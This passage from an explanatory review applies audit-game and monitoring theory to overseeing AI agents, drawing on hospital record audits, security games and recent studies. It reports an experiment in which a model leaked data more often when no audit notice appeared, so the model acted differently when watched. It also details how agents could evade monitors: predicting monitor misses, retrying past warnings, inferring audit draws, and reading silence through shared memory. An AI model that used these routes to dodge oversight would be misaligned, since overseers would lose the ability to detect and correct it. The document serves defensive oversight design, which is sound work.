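Suppose again that ten of the company's 10,000 daily actions are violations, and that its monitor has a false positive rate of 1% and a false negative rate of 10%. The monitor flags nine of the violations and about 100 of the 9,990 harmless actions, so only 8% of its alerts are true. With just one violation a day, less than 1% would be true. For half the alerts to be true with ten violations a day, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.09%.

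Even so, the alerts help a great deal. If the staff spread 100 audits at random over all 10,000 actions, they find one violation every ten days on average. If they spend the same audits on the 109 alerts, they find about eight a day. But violations the monitor misses are then never audited, so an agent that can predict those misses can violate the rules without being audited.

Agarwal and colleagues include a hidden random review of unflagged outputs in their design, so that the overseer can still see missed errors. However, a small review finds only common errors. In the example, where one violation a day is missed, ten random audits a day would take nearly three years on average to find one. If agents learned to evade the alerts and 1% of unflagged actions became violations, the same audit rate would find one about every ten days.

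Much of the research on this problem uses hospital records. *Get Your Workload in Order* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2018) reports that staff at Vanderbilt University Medical Center open patient records about 1.8 million times on a workday and set off more than 30,000 alerts. Hospitals give employees broad access because care is urgent and unpredictable, and they rely on later audits to catch people who look up a neighbour or a celebrity. A company that gives AI agents broad permissions is in a similar position.

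### Penalties that are costly to the overseer

Blocki, Christin and colleagues (2013), in *Audit Games*, had such a hospital in mind when they added a choice of penalty to the security game. The overseer has one audit to allocate among n targets and also sets a penalty x between 0 and 1. The agent pays x only if an audit catches it. The overseer bears a cost of a × x in every case, because heavy fines create a fearful workplace and reduce productivity. In the notation of the security game, if the agent commits a violation at target t, the payoffs are

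overseer: c_t × O_c(t) + (1 − c_t) × O_u(t) − a × x

agent: c_t × (A_c(t) − x) + (1 − c_t) × A_u(t).

This is harder to solve because coverage and penalty are multiplied together in the agent's payoff. For any fixed penalty, the overseer can solve linear programs as before. But the overseer's payoff may rise and fall several times as the penalty grows, so a simple search can choose the wrong penalty. Searching a grid fine enough to avoid that error takes too long.

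Blocki and colleagues avoided this difficulty. Apart from some simple special cases, every target under the best policy either receives no audits or is exactly as attractive to the agent as the target the agent attacks. The overseer can therefore sort the targets, consider one case for each possible dividing line between the two groups, and solve each case by finding the roots of a polynomial. This method gets as close to the best policy as the overseer likes in a reasonable time. They proved this as a theorem and used the hospital only as a motivating example.

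In the earlier example with a payment, a deployment and an export, the overseer had 0.8 audits per period and a penalty of 10, could not deter the agent, and lost 2.68 per period. With the same audits, a penalty of 16.5 would deter the agent fully. This increase is better than staying at 10 if each extra unit of penalty harms the overseer by less than about 0.4 per period. For an AI agent, that harm might be lost usefulness, since a model trained under heavy penalties could start refusing legitimate work.

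### Which alerts to audit first

In the model in *Get Your Workload in Order*, the overseer audits the types of alert in an order drawn at random each day. If the overseer always ranked them by the harm a violation would do, someone who knew the ranking could choose a violation that sets off a low-ranked alert. Each type also has a fixed cap on its audits, so that one type cannot use up the whole budget.

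The number of false alerts of each type varies from day to day, and the overseer knows the pattern from past logs. A violation's chance of being caught is the average share of alerts of its type that the staff reach. Each potential violator picks the record with the highest expected gain, and the overseer chooses the policy that minimizes the violators' total gain.

Finding the best policy is NP-hard even when the order is fixed, because choosing the caps is at least as hard as the knapsack problem (packing the most valuable set of items under a weight limit). Yan and colleagues use an approximate method that adds promising orders one at a time and shrinks generous caps until this stops helping. They tested it on an invented case with five employees, eight files and four alert types, small enough to find the optimum by brute force. The search for caps came within 1% of the optimum after trying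 about 2.5% of the possible combinations.

One of the optimal policies from that test shows how the random order works. The four types produced an average of 6, 5, 4 and 4 alerts a day, and the gain from an undetected violation rose from 3.4 for type 1 to 4.3 for type 4. With ten audits a day, the best policy capped each type at three audits and began with type 4 on 53% of days and type 1 on the rest. On a typical day, the first three types in the order received three audits each and the last received one. Type 1 never came last, although violators gained least from it, because it produced the most alerts and so needed more audits for the same coverage. Average coverage works out at roughly 50% for type 1 and 55% for types 3 and 4.

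The larger tests used two real datasets. One held 48.6 million record accesses at Vanderbilt over 28 workdays in 2017, with alerts for employees who shared a surname, department, address or neighbourhood with the patient. The other held 1,000 credit applications. On both datasets, the method clearly outperformed simpler ways of ordering the alerts. But the hospital data supplied only the volume of alerts. The researchers sampled 50 employees and 50 patients, assumed that every employee would consider a violation, and chose payoffs they call *ad hoc*. The comparison therefore shows that the policy does well against the violators in the model, but the researchers did not test whether it would catch more real ones.

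Later work suggests that computing the best audit allocation can be even harder. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) studies agents that can manipulate several of the features on which a system judges them. If the overseer audits only a few features, it can compute the best allocation exactly. If there are many, and agents differ in how easily they can manipulate each, the problem is as hard as finding the most densely connected group of a given size in a network. Under a standard assumption in computer science, no fast method can then get arbitrarily close to the best allocation, whereas the method of Blocki and colleagues can do so for their simpler game. An overseer can avoid much of this difficulty by sorting actions into a few broad classes, but the resulting policy is cruder.

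### Warning a suspected violator

An overseer can also respond to an alert by warning the suspect. In 2018 Vanderbilt began showing a pop-up when an employee opened the record of a prominent patient. The employee had to give a reason for the access and knew that an audit might follow. In *To Warn or Not to Warn* (2019), Yan, Xu and colleagues worked out when such a warning should appear.

In their model, alerts arrive one at a time during an audit cycle, such as a day. The overseer decides at random whether to show the user a warning for each alert, then audits some of the alerts at the end of the cycle. A warned user can proceed or quit, and a violator who quits gains nothing and does no harm. The overseer commits to the joint probabilities of warning and auditing, and the violator knows them.

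Suppose the agent gains 10 from an unaudited violation and loses 10 from an audited one, while the overseer loses 10 from an unaudited violation and nothing from an audited one. The overseer can audit 40% of such alerts. Without warnings, the agent expects to gain 2 from a violation, so it commits one, and the overseer expects to lose 6. Now suppose the overseer treats the alerts as follows.

| | Audit | No audit |
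|---|---|---|
| Warning | 40% | 40% |
| No warning | 0% | 20% |

A warned agent faces an even chance of an audit, so it has nothing to gain by proceeding and is assumed to quit. The agent succeeds only in the 20% of cases without a warning. It still expects to gain 2, but the overseer's expected loss falls from 6 to 2 with no extra audits.

*To Warn or Not to Warn* proves that this holds more generally. The best warning scheme has the same coverage as the best policy without warnings, and the overseer never does worse with it. The overseer should issue warnings only for the type of alert that the violator finds most attractive. Under payoffs that are common in practice, the overseer should never audit an unwarned alert of that type, as in the table.

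One objection is that an agent could keep trying until no warning appears. The researchers reply that quitting after a warning practically identifies the violator, so the overseer can hold back a few audits for people who make repeated attempts. This defence is weaker against AI agents, because they normally try another route when blocked. An agent that made five apparently unrelated attempts would have a 67% chance of avoiding a warning at least once. The defence works only if the overseer links attempts across sessions and copies of the agent, which a company that runs all the copies itself should be able to do.

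Warnings also lead some honest users to give up legitimate tasks. The model accounts for this loss, which is greatest early in the cycle, when many alerts are still to come. If past logs suggest that no more alerts will arrive near the end of the cycle, the overseer may use up the audit budget before then and be unable to audit a late violation. To prevent this, the researchers stop lowering the forecast of future alerts near the end, which spreads the remaining audits more thinly.

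The test of the scheme used more than 10 million accesses and 26,000 alerts from Vanderbilt. The overseer's expected payoff was consistently higher than under game-theoretic policies without warnings. As in the 2018 study, the violator was simulated, and the data do not show how real employees responded to the warnings.

### A cheap look before the audit

*The Power of Initial Investigation in Audit Games* (Liu and Shen, 2026) models an overseer with a small budget for preliminary investigations, such as an interview or a quick look at the accounts, and a separate budget for full audits. An investigation is more likely to turn up a clue at a target where a violation occurred, but it can also turn up a false clue or miss a violation.

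Investigations let the overseer deter violations with fewer audits. Deterrence depends on the chance of an audit if the agent commits a violation at a target, but most targets have no violation, so use of the audit budget depends mainly on the chance of an audit when there is none. Suppose the overseer wants 50% coverage of a target, and an investigation produces a clue 80% of the time after a violation and 10% of the time otherwise. The overseer can investigate 62.5% of the time and audit only when a clue appears. A violation still has a 50% chance of leading to an audit (0.625 × 0.8), but a target without a violation is audited only 6.25% of the time (0.625 × 0.1) instead of 50%.

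Liu and Shen prove that the overseer loses nothing by always auditing a target where it finds a clue. They also show, less intuitively, that the overseer need not investigate the target it expects the agent to attack. Investigating other targets is more useful because the overseer can then cover them with fewer audits and use the rest on the expected target. Finding the best policy is too hard in general, so Liu and Shen let each audit depend only on the clue from the same target. This turns the problem into a series of convex programs that standard software can solve.

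They tested the method on 100 randomly generated games and used no real audit data. In the games with 50 targets, an audit budget of 5 and an investigation budget of 0.1, investigations helped the overseer considerably when they were cheap and accurate. In a further test, investigations saved more in audits than they cost at every level of accuracy tried. The most expensive investigations in the first test cost half as much as an audit. Having a second AI model reread a flagged transcript would probably cost far less than a human audit, so the approach is promising for AI agents.

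Audit rates can also depend on suspicion that builds up over time. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (2026) models a provider that runs AI models for others and has money at stake if it cheats. The audit rate rises with a suspicion score, which fades to zero while the provider is honest. In one calculated example, deterring cheating required a baseline audit rate of 37% when audits did not depend on the score and 14.5% when they depended on it moderately. This relies on the provider caring about future income, and an AI agent without memory between sessions may not.

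### When more alerts weaken deterrence

Liu and Shen's rule of auditing every clue requires enough auditors. The budget in their model limits only the average number of audits, so on some days there may be more clues than the staff can follow up. A more sensitive monitor can then make violations less likely to be caught. In the example at the start of this section, 100 audits among 109 alerts gave each violation an 83% chance of being caught. Suppose the company adjusts the monitor to miss only 2% of violations, which raises its false positive rate from 1% to 5%. There are now about 509 alerts a day, and if the staff audit 100 of them at random, a violation's chance of being caught falls to 19%. An agent that gains 10 from a violation and loses 10 if caught would have complied before the change but not after it.

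*Queue & AI* (2026) describes how reviewers adapt to such a backlog. Each minute spent on one output delays everything behind it, so reviewers set a higher threshold for what is worth checking. They lower the threshold when missed errors do more harm or review is more effective. An adversarial agent might exploit this by taking many suspicious but harmless actions before a violation.

Jin and colleagues add a violator that adapts after it is caught. In their model, a regulator commits to a detection technology and a firm decides whether to do something harmful. If the regulator detects and punishes the conduct, the firm can pay to redesign it into a modified violation, which the regulator must detect again. Because sanctions are limited, the game has three possible equilibria: the firm complies from the start, does harm but stops once the regulator recognizes it, or keeps redesigning indefinitely.

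Better AI monitoring can lead the firm to stop when caught instead of redesigning endlessly, but only if the regulator invests more than a threshold amount. Below the threshold, the regulator detects more violations and has more work, yet total harm may not fall, because the firm responds to each detection with a new version. If the firm can also use AI to make redesign cheaper, the threshold rises.

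This part of the model fits AI agents well, because an agent can generate a modified attempt in seconds with little effort. An overseer may therefore gain more from limiting the number of attempts than from further improving detection. Claude Code sets such a limit by stopping the agent after three blocks in a row, although this rule only applies to actions that the monitor has recognized as suspicious.

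All these calculations assume that the overseer knows how often violations occur and how well the monitor works. In practice, it learns this only from the actions it audits, and busy staff can easily drop random audits of unflagged actions. *Dynamic Monitoring* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2026) finds that the need for data can strengthen deterrence. In the basic inspection game, an overseer that has not committed to a policy reduces its audits when they find nothing. An overseer that values the information from audits has a reason to continue them, which lowers the equilibrium rate of violations.

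### Many agents and the worst equilibrium

When many agents respond to the same audit policy, there may be several equilibria, and the overseer cannot choose among them. In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) have the overseer prepare for the worst one. In their model, each agent reports a type, which may differ from its true type, and higher reports earn larger payments. Their main example is a US benefit programme for people with less than $2,000 in countable assets, where officials can check only some claims. An AI counterpart might be a group of programming agents that report how thoroughly they tested their code and get faster approval for better reports.

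The overseer commits to an audit vector, which gives the probability p_k of auditing a report of type k. A false report of type k has an expected value of

pay(k) − p_k × pen(k),

where pay(k) is the payment and pen(k) the penalty for a detected lie. An honest agent simply receives the payment for its true type. Agents therefore lie if their true type pays less than the most valuable lie, and tell the truth if it pays more.

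An equalized audit vector makes the tempting lies worth the same amount, u. This requires

p_k = (pay(k) − u) / pen(k)

for each report that pays at least u, and no audits of the others. As in ORIGAMI, extra audits of a report that is already less tempting would be wasted. The overseer then audits all but one of these reports very slightly more, so that anyone who lies chooses the remaining one. This lets the overseer steer liars towards the false report that suits it best. With m types, it needs to compare only about m² such vectors to get as close as it likes to the best policy.

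One simulation has three types, with payments of 1, 2 and 3 and penalties that are each 1.5 higher than the payment. To make every agent honest, the overseer must lower the value of lying to just below 1. It does this by auditing slightly more than 29% of the middle reports, slightly more than 44% of the top ones and none of the lowest.

Auditing slightly more matters because agents who are indifferent between lying and honesty may lie. In a two-type example, low-type agents are indifferent when the overseer audits exactly 25% of high reports. In the worst equilibrium they all lie, and the overseer's payoff is 0.25. If the overseer audits just over 25%, they are all honest, and the payoff is almost 1.875. As in Kroer's inspection game, there is no exact optimum, but a small margin above the threshold lowers the payoff very little.

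Higher penalties and cheaper audits never hurt this overseer, who can use Becker's tradeoff to replace audits with penalties. In another simulation, however, when most agents belonged to the top type, the overseer did better by letting the rest falsely claim it than by paying for enough audits to stop them. An overseer of AI agents who underestimates the harm from false reports could therefore choose a policy that tolerates them.

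Das and colleagues also consider adaptive audits, where the overseer sees all the reports before it sets the audit probabilities. It could, for example, threaten to audit everyone if too many agents claim the top type. They prove that the overseer can do equally well by fixing suitable probabilities in advance, provided that the penalty grows proportionally no faster than the payment and each agent is too small to affect the overall pattern of reports. Under these conditions, each agent responds only to the audit probabilities it ends up facing. A penalty equal to the payment plus a fixed fee meets the first condition. Virginia's penalty for toll evasion, which is the unpaid toll plus up to $100, has this form.

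If the overseer does not know the mix of types, it can try different audit vectors and favour those that worked well. Das and colleagues prove that the overseer's average extra loss relative to the best fixed vector in hindsight shrinks towards zero over many rounds, even if the mix keeps changing. The overseer still has to know the payments and penalties.

### When the agents are copies of one model

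The assumption that each agent is too small to matter suits benefit claimants better than AI agents. If a company runs thousands of copies of one model, a change in that model can alter all their reports at once. Adaptive audits may then be valuable, because a sudden shift in the reports is evidence. Other work on inspection allows for agents that influence one another. *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (2015), for example, models one inspector and a large number of interacting parties.

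The hospital models' assumption that violations are a negligible share of alerts can also fail when agents are copies of one model. Suppose that 1,000 of the company's 10,000 daily actions are the same violation by such copies, and the monitor has its original error rates. It flags 900 violations and 90 harmless actions. With 100 audits, each violation has only a 9% chance of being caught, compared with 83% when there were ten violations. Yet about 91 of the 100 audits find a violation, so the overseer learns of the problem on the first day. It can then suspend or retrain the model, which affects every copy, including those it did not catch.

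This favours the overseer only if the monitor's misses are independent. If the monitor misses a particular kind of violation in one copy, it will probably miss it in every copy. All 1,000 violations might then pass without an alert, and the overseer would have to rely on its random audits of unflagged actions. Ten such audits a day would find about one violation.

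## Theory: what the agent can observe about the audits

An agent might know the audit policy, for example that the overseer audits 20% of data exports. It might also know the draw, which determines whether the action it is about to take will be audited, or the record of past audits, such as how many actions have passed since the last one. The overseer usually benefits when the agent knows the policy, because the threat of an audit deters only an agent that believes it. If the agent knows the draw, it can evade a random audit as easily as a fixed rule. If it knows the record, it can compare the policy with what the overseer does.

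### When it does not matter whether the agent sees the policy

Security games assume that the agent observes the audit policy before it acts. If it cannot, the overseer and the agent in effect choose at the same time, and a Nash equilibrium is the better model. The two models can lead to very different policies. In the two-by-two game that An and Tambe use, the overseer never audits in the Nash equilibrium, but its best commitment is to audit one time in three, assuming the agent complies when indifferent. An overseer with no idea what the agent can observe would not know which policy to use.

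Yin, Korzhyk and colleagues (2010) showed in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* that this dilemma disappears in many security games, because the overseer's best commitment is also a Nash equilibrium strategy. The result requires two conditions. First, covering a target that the agent attacks must help the overseer and hurt the agent, which rules out games where the audit comes too late to be useful. Second, if one audit can cover a group of targets, the overseer must also be able to cover only part of that group, whichever part it chooses. The second condition is always met when each audit examines a single action.

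Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014) prove this in the extended version. When the two sides choose at the same time, the overseer's equilibrium policies are exactly those that minimize the value of the agent's best violation. Suppose the best commitment left the agent with more than this minimum. The overseer could switch to a policy that achieves the minimum, then reduce its coverage slightly so that the agent still chose among the same targets as before. Those targets would now have more coverage than under the supposed best commitment, so the overseer would be better off, which is a contradiction. The proof needs the condition about groups because the overseer must be able to reduce coverage of one target without changing coverage of the others.

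In the earlier example with a payment, a deployment and an export, the overseer should therefore choose coverage of 0.42, 0.27 and 0.11 whether or not the agent can see it. The overseer loses 2.68 per period if the agent sees the coverage and breaks ties in the overseer's favour, compared with 3.67 in the Nash equilibrium. In that equilibrium, the agent picks the export 56% of the time, the deployment 28% and the payment 17%.

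Korzhyk and colleagues also construct a game where the equivalence fails. In audit terms, a reviewer can read one of two session logs, the first containing actions 1 and 2 and the second containing actions 3 and 4. The table gives each side's payoff if the agent commits a violation at each action, first with an audit and then without one.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 or 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
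| Overseer | 10, 9 | −2, −3 | 1, 0 |
| Agent | 2, 5 | 3, 4 | 0, 1 |

Action 1 could be a harmless decoy that the overseer wants the agent to attack. Reading the first log more often reduces the decoy's appeal faster than it reduces action 2's. The overseer does best by committing to read the first log exactly half the time, so that the agent still attacks the decoy and the overseer gets 9.5. If the agent cannot see the policy, reading the log less often does not influence its choice. Actions 3 and 4 never tempt the agent, so the overseer might as well always read the first log. The agent then attacks action 2 and the overseer gets −2.

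The air marshals' schedules have this structure because marshals fly whole tours. In principle, a marshal could travel as an ordinary passenger on one leg, but would then have to not intervene if that flight were hijacked, and the attacker would have to believe that the marshal wouldn't. An overseer of AI agents can meet the condition more easily by having software show the reviewer only the selected actions from a log, though the reviewer then doesn't see the surrounding context.

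Several violations at once can also break the equivalence, even if each audit covers one action. In another game from Korzhyk and colleagues, the overseer has one audit for three actions and the agent commits two violations. The overseer loses 11 from a violation at action 1, or 10 if that action is audited. It loses 3 from a violation at action 2 or 3, or nothing if that action is audited. The best commitment is to audit action 1 with probability two-thirds. An audit there reduces the loss by only 1, but the threat of one leads the agent to choose the other two actions, and the overseer loses 5 on average. If the agent cannot see the policy, the threat does not deter it, so the overseer leaves action 1 unaudited. The agent then always commits a violation there, and the overseer loses 12.5 on average.

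In this game, it is much safer to assume that the agent can see the overseer's policy. If the overseer makes the best commitment and the agent turns out not to see it, the loss is 12.83, only 0.33 more than under the Nash policy. If the overseer uses the Nash policy and the agent does see it, the overseer loses 7.5 more than it had to.

To find out how common such failures are, the researchers generated 1,000 random ten-target games for each of many settings. With a single attack, the best commitment failed to be a Nash strategy in fewer than 6% of games, even when audits covered fixed groups. Failures were much more common with two or three attacks. Copies of one AI model acting at the same time resemble the case with several attacks, so a company that runs many copies cannot rely on the theorem.

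### Partial knowledge of the policy

Most agents will know something about the audit policy, but not all of it. Korzhyk and colleagues propose a larger game in which the agent observes the policy with some probability. If the same policy is best when the agent always observes it and when it never does, that policy is also best at every probability in between. For games where the best policies differ, *Solving Stackelberg Games with Uncertain Observability* (Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr, 2011) gives an algorithm that alternates between a Nash solver and a Stackelberg solver until it reaches a solution. The overseer still has to supply the probability of observation, which would be little more than a guess for most AI agents.

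In 1995 the economist Kyle Bagwell raised the concern that a leader who commits to a fixed choice might lose the entire advantage of commitment if the follower observes it with slight error. According to Korzhyk and colleagues, the debate that followed showed that the advantage survives when the leader commits to a mixed strategy, as in random audits.

*Security Games with Limited Surveillance*, by An, Kempe and colleagues, drops the assumption of full knowledge in a different way. The attacker sees only a limited number of the defender's past choices and forms its beliefs from them. A less informed agent can be more dangerous, as the earlier example shows. Suppose the agent watches one period and expects the next to be the same. If it saw an audit of the payment, it attacks the deployment, and otherwise it attacks the payment. It never attacks the export, the violation that harms the overseer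 least. Against coverage of 0.42, 0.27 and 0.11, this agent gains exactly as much as an informed one, but the overseer's loss rises from 2.68 to 5.20.

An overseer who knew that the agent learned this way could reduce the loss to 4.48 by choosing the best coverage against it, which is about 0.59 for the payment, 0.21 for the deployment and none for the export. A fully informed agent would respond to that coverage by attacking the export, for a loss of 3. In this example, preparing for an ignorant agent adds only 0.32 to the loss if the agent is well informed, while preparing for a well-informed agent adds 0.72 if the agent is ignorant. The example is small and its agent is crude, but it is a reason to test an audit policy against poorly informed agents as well as fully informed ones.

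Attackers also choose how much surveillance to do. An, Brown and colleagues, in *Security Games with Surveillance Cost and Optimal Timing of Attack Execution*, model an attacker whose surveillance reduces its utility, so it must decide when to stop watching and attack. An and Tambe expect terrorists to watch carefully before their one attack, but expect poachers to put less effort into surveillance because they attack repeatedly with less at stake each time. *Risk-Averse Strategies for Security Games with Execution and Observational Uncertainty* shows that standard policies perform poorly when the defender carries out its schedule imperfectly or the attacker misreads it, and gives an algorithm for policies that withstand both.

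AI agents do not fit neatly into any of these categories. An agent that starts every session with an empty memory remembers no earlier audits, but a thousand copies that write to a shared memory could together observe more audits than any terrorist cell. A model trained under an audit policy may respond to it without explicitly knowing it, because the average penalty has already shaped its behaviour. Kim and colleagues point out that people who label training data can often work out which samples or annotators tend to get a second check, even if nobody publishes the rule.

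### How one audit can reveal another

A policy can have the right coverage and still let an agent infer from one audit which other streams will be audited. Suppose that four streams of actions share two audits, and each stream has a coverage of one half. One way to achieve this is to toss a coin and audit either streams 1 and 2 or streams 3 and 4. An agent that learns of an audit in stream 1 then knows that streams 3 and 4 will not be audited. Another way is to choose among all six possible pairs with equal probability. If the agent learns of an audit in stream 1, each other stream still has a one-third chance of an audit.

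The two methods have identical coverage, so they are equivalent in the basic security game. Haifeng Xu and colleagues studied the case where the attacker learns whether some targets are covered before choosing one, which breaks this equivalence. The table shows the difference for an agent that gains 10 from an unaudited violation and loses 10 from an audited one. The agent learns whether the overseer is auditing stream 1, then decides whether to commit a violation in one of the other streams.

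| Method | Coverage of the others if stream 1 is audited | Coverage of the others if it is not | Agent's average gain | Audits per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two fixed pairs | 100% for stream 2, 0% for 3 and 4 | 0% for stream 2, 100% for 3 and 4 | 10 | 2 |
| All six pairs | 33% | 67% | 1.67 | 2 |
| Separate draw for each stream | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 to 4 |

With fixed pairs, the agent always finds a safe stream. With all six pairs, it complies unless it learns of an audit in stream 1, in which case it gains an average of 3.33. No method that uses exactly two audits can reduce this gain, because after an audit in stream 1 only one audit remains for three streams, so at least one of them has coverage of a third or less. With separate draws, the agent learns nothing about the other streams from an audit in stream 1, but this method requires more than two audits 31% of the time. An overseer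 with some spare capacity can therefore keep the agent from inferring where the other audits will fall by letting the number of audits vary.

Maximum-entropy sampling extends the six-pair method to unequal coverage. Entropy measures how unpredictable a random choice is. If P(S) is the probability of auditing the set of actions S, the entropy is

−Σ P(S) log P(S),

summed over all the sets that the overseer could audit. Many different probabilities P(S) can produce the same coverage, and the overseer picks the ones with the highest entropy. When the number of audits is fixed, this has a simple form. The program gives each action a weight, makes the probability of each set proportional to the product of its members' weights, and adjusts the weights until every action has the right coverage. In the example all four weights are equal, so all six pairs are equally likely.

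This is a sensible default because the overseer does not need to know which part of the draw might leak. It is not always the best policy against a particular leak, and in some cases the coverage leaves only one possible policy. With three actions and two audits, for example, the coverage determines the probability of every pair.

The problem is worst when audits are few or come in groups. If a company draws 100 of its 10,000 daily actions at random, learning that one action was audited lowers the chance that any other was drawn only from 1% to 0.99%. But if reviewers read whole sessions, an audit of the first action in a session implies an audit of all the rest, so the overseer needs to keep the draw secret until the session ends. A schedule can also let the agent predict later audits from earlier ones. *Adversarial patrolling games* (Vorobeychik, An and Tambe, 2012) studies an attacker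 who sees where the defender is now and reasons about where it can go next. A rota that moves one reviewer from payments to deployments to exports has this weakness, which a fresh random draw each period would remove.

### Keeping the draw secret from AI agents

Even a partial leak can ruin deterrence. Suppose again that an agent gains 10 from an unaudited violation and loses 10 from an audited one, and that it gets a hint about the draw, which is right 75% of the time. Without the hint, any coverage above 50% would deter it. At 60% coverage, a hint that no audit is coming lowers the chance of an audit to one in three, so the agent commits the violation. The overseer would need coverage above 75% to deter it, or above 99% if the hint were right 99% of the time.

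*Blindfold*, from October 2026, examines a different use of audits, which is to measure how often an AI agent breaks the rules. If the overseer audits a random 20% of sessions, it can count each violation it finds as five and divide by the total number of sessions. This estimate is right on average for any agent, whatever its motives, as long as the agent's behaviour does not depend on the draw. If it does, the estimate falls short by

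(1 − e) × (violation rate without audits − violation rate with audits),

where e is the share of sessions audited.

The paper's condition for avoiding this error, pre-commit noninterference, is that nothing the agent can perceive before its action becomes irreversible may depend on the draw. A number D between 0 and 1 measures how far a system falls short of this condition. D is 0 if the agent's view is statistically the same with and without an audit, and 1 if the two views never overlap. The error can be as large as (1 − e) × D, and the estimate is unbiased against every possible agent only if D is 0. In a constructed simulation, an artificial adversary that was told the draw attempted violations in 79.2% of 500 sessions, while the estimate was 0% with an upper limit of 6.1%.

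More audits reduce the bias somewhat but do not remove it. They also narrow the margin of error, so the overseer becomes confident in a wrong figure sooner. In one test, raising the audit rate from 5% to 20% caused failure after about 1,600 sessions instead of about 4,900.

*Blindfold* ranks its defences by preference. The safest is to audit only after the action has taken effect, since a draw made then cannot influence what the agent did. This is impossible if the audit must be able to stop the action, or if the overseer may not store the data the audit needs. Next is a silent audit, which runs in the background and changes nothing the agent can perceive. If a trace is unavoidable, the overseer can make a fresh draw for every checked action, so that earlier draws carry no information about the next one. It can also show audit notices at random, independently of the real draw. If the audit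 rate depends on the agent's past behaviour, the draw should include a secret key, because the agent could otherwise compute the result.

Making a separate random draw for each action to decide whether to audit it gives a rate of violations per action. Converting that rate into violations per session gave a figure that was too high by a factor of at least 1.7 in the researchers' data.

The overseer can also test its own system for leaks, because it knows every draw and can compare what the agent would perceive with and without an audit. The researchers did this 1,000 times on a monitor they had built. The monitor's decisions and the recorded text of its responses were always identical, yet the system still revealed the draw in another way. An overseer therefore has to check everything that reaches the agent, and even then, a test that finds no leak doesn't prove that none exists.

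To test whether a real model would use such information, the researchers gave GPT-4.1 mini, a small and now old model, office tasks in which some messages contained hostile instructions to leak data unless it saw an audit notice. Across 560 combinations of task and instruction, it leaked data 22.1% of the time without a notice and 14.6% of the time with one. The researchers then resampled these results to simulate runs of 4,000 sessions with 20% audited. An upper limit meant to exceed the true violation rate in unaudited sessions at least 95% of the time did so in only 0.7% of runs when audits came with a visible notice, compared with 99.3% when audits were silent.

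A live run of 4,000 sessions gave similar results. With visible notices, the upper limit ended at 19.0%, below the actual violation rate of 20.5%, while the limit from silent audits never fell below the actual rate. The researchers chose this analysis after the run, and their preregistered test was less conclusive.

The experiments establish the fairly narrow result that the agent followed an explicit instruction to look for a notice. When the hostile message did not mention notices, the violation rate among the most vulnerable cases was still lower with a notice (75.7%) than without one (83.1%), but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Each session started afresh, so the agent could not learn about audits over time. The mathematical result does not depend on the experiments, and it agrees with Joshua Gans and Richard Holden's condition that random oversight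 must be unlearnable before the agent acts.

### What an agent learns when no audits come

Even if an overseer keeps every random draw secret, an agent can learn a lot from the record of past audits. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (Lukyanov, 2026) models a firm that sees whether an audit takes place in each period but does not know how capable its inspector is. A constrained inspector audits with a low fixed probability q. A functioning inspector chooses between low and high effort, both of which give an audit probability above q. The firm either always complies or is strategic and violates when it benefits from doing so. An audit detects a violation with probability d, and detection ends the relationship.

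Each period without an audit makes it more likely that the inspector is constrained. If x is the functioning inspector's audit rate, a missed audit multiplies the odds of a constrained inspector by

(1 − q) / (1 − x).

In Lukyanov's numerical example, q is 2%, low effort gives an audit rate of 20% and high effort gives 80%. The firm initially thinks both types are equally likely, so if it expects high effort from a functioning inspector, it puts the chance of an audit at 41%. One missed audit multiplies the odds that the inspector is not functioning by 4.9 and lowers the expected chance of an audit to 15%. A second lowers it to 5%.

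The firm gains 1 from an undetected violation and loses 4 from a detected one, and d is 90%. If it cared only about the current period, it would violate whenever it expected an audit less than 22% of the time, so a single missed audit would be enough. A firm that also values the future has more to lose from detection, so it waits for more missed audits before violating. If it discounts the next period's payoffs by 10%, it is certain to violate once the expected audit rate falls below about 9%. Two missed audits would be enough if the firm expected high effort, and twelve would be enough even if it expected low effort, which makes each missed audit less informative.

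Lukyanov calls the result a capacity trap. After a long enough silence, every strategic firm violates even though every functioning inspector is working as hard as possible. Extra effort does not restore deterrence, because the firm no longer believes that its inspector has the capacity to act. The theorem guarantees this outcome in every equilibrium, but only after 575 silent periods with the 10% discount, or 9,892 with a 1% discount. Most of that length comes from the part of the proof that shows the inspector works hard. These figures are upper bounds and are a poor guide to how soon a real firm would fall into the trap.

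A clean audit, one that finds no violation, has the opposite effect. In the example with high effort, it makes the odds that the inspector is constrained 40 times smaller, which more than offsets two missed audits. Audits that find nothing therefore help deter later violations. An overseer that judges its audits only by the violations they uncover overlooks this benefit.

Steady capacity also performs better in the model than occasional bursts. Lukyanov compares two systems with the same average audit rate of 11.2%. In the first, the constrained inspector audits 10% of the time and the functioning one 70%. In the second, the rates are 10.6% and 40%. After a missed audit, the expected rate falls to 10.4% in the first system but only to 11.0% in the second. The steadier system reduces the expected loss over two periods only slightly, from 12.96 to 12.94, and the model leaves out the cost of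 building either system.

How far this applies to AI agents depends mainly on memory. An agent that forgets everything between sessions never observes a long run without audits, but agents with a shared memory could observe one very quickly. Suppose they think that either 1% or 0.1% of actions are audited. Each unaudited action multiplies the odds of the lower rate by only 1.009, but about 250 in a row multiply them by ten. A company whose agents take 10,000 actions a day would reach that number in just over half an hour.

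An overseer could avoid this by hiding clean audits as well as the draws. A compliant agent would then learn nothing when it heard nothing, because it couldn't tell a clean audit from no audit. But an agent that tried violations would still learn from each one that went unpunished. Lukyanov cites work by Cheynel, Cianciaruso and Zhou in which unpunished violations lower the perceived quality of the monitor and lead to escalating fraud.

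### Whether to announce the audit rate

Commitment works only if the agent believes in it, which is the main reason to announce the audit rate. In Kroer's inspection game, commitment lowers violations from 20% to zero with almost no extra audits. An announcement also makes the agent's response easier to predict. Korzhyk and colleagues note that an agent needs to know only its own payoffs to respond to a policy it can see, but must also work out the overseer's payoffs if the policy is hidden.

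If an agent maximizes its expected payoff, vagueness about coverage affects its behavior only by changing the average coverage it expects, because the expected payoff from a violation is linear in coverage. An agent that thinks coverage is equally likely to be 30% or 70% behaves just as it would if it knew coverage was 50%. Ambiguity can deter people who dislike unknown risks, which experimenters have tested, but there is no theoretical reason to expect an AI agent to share that dislike.

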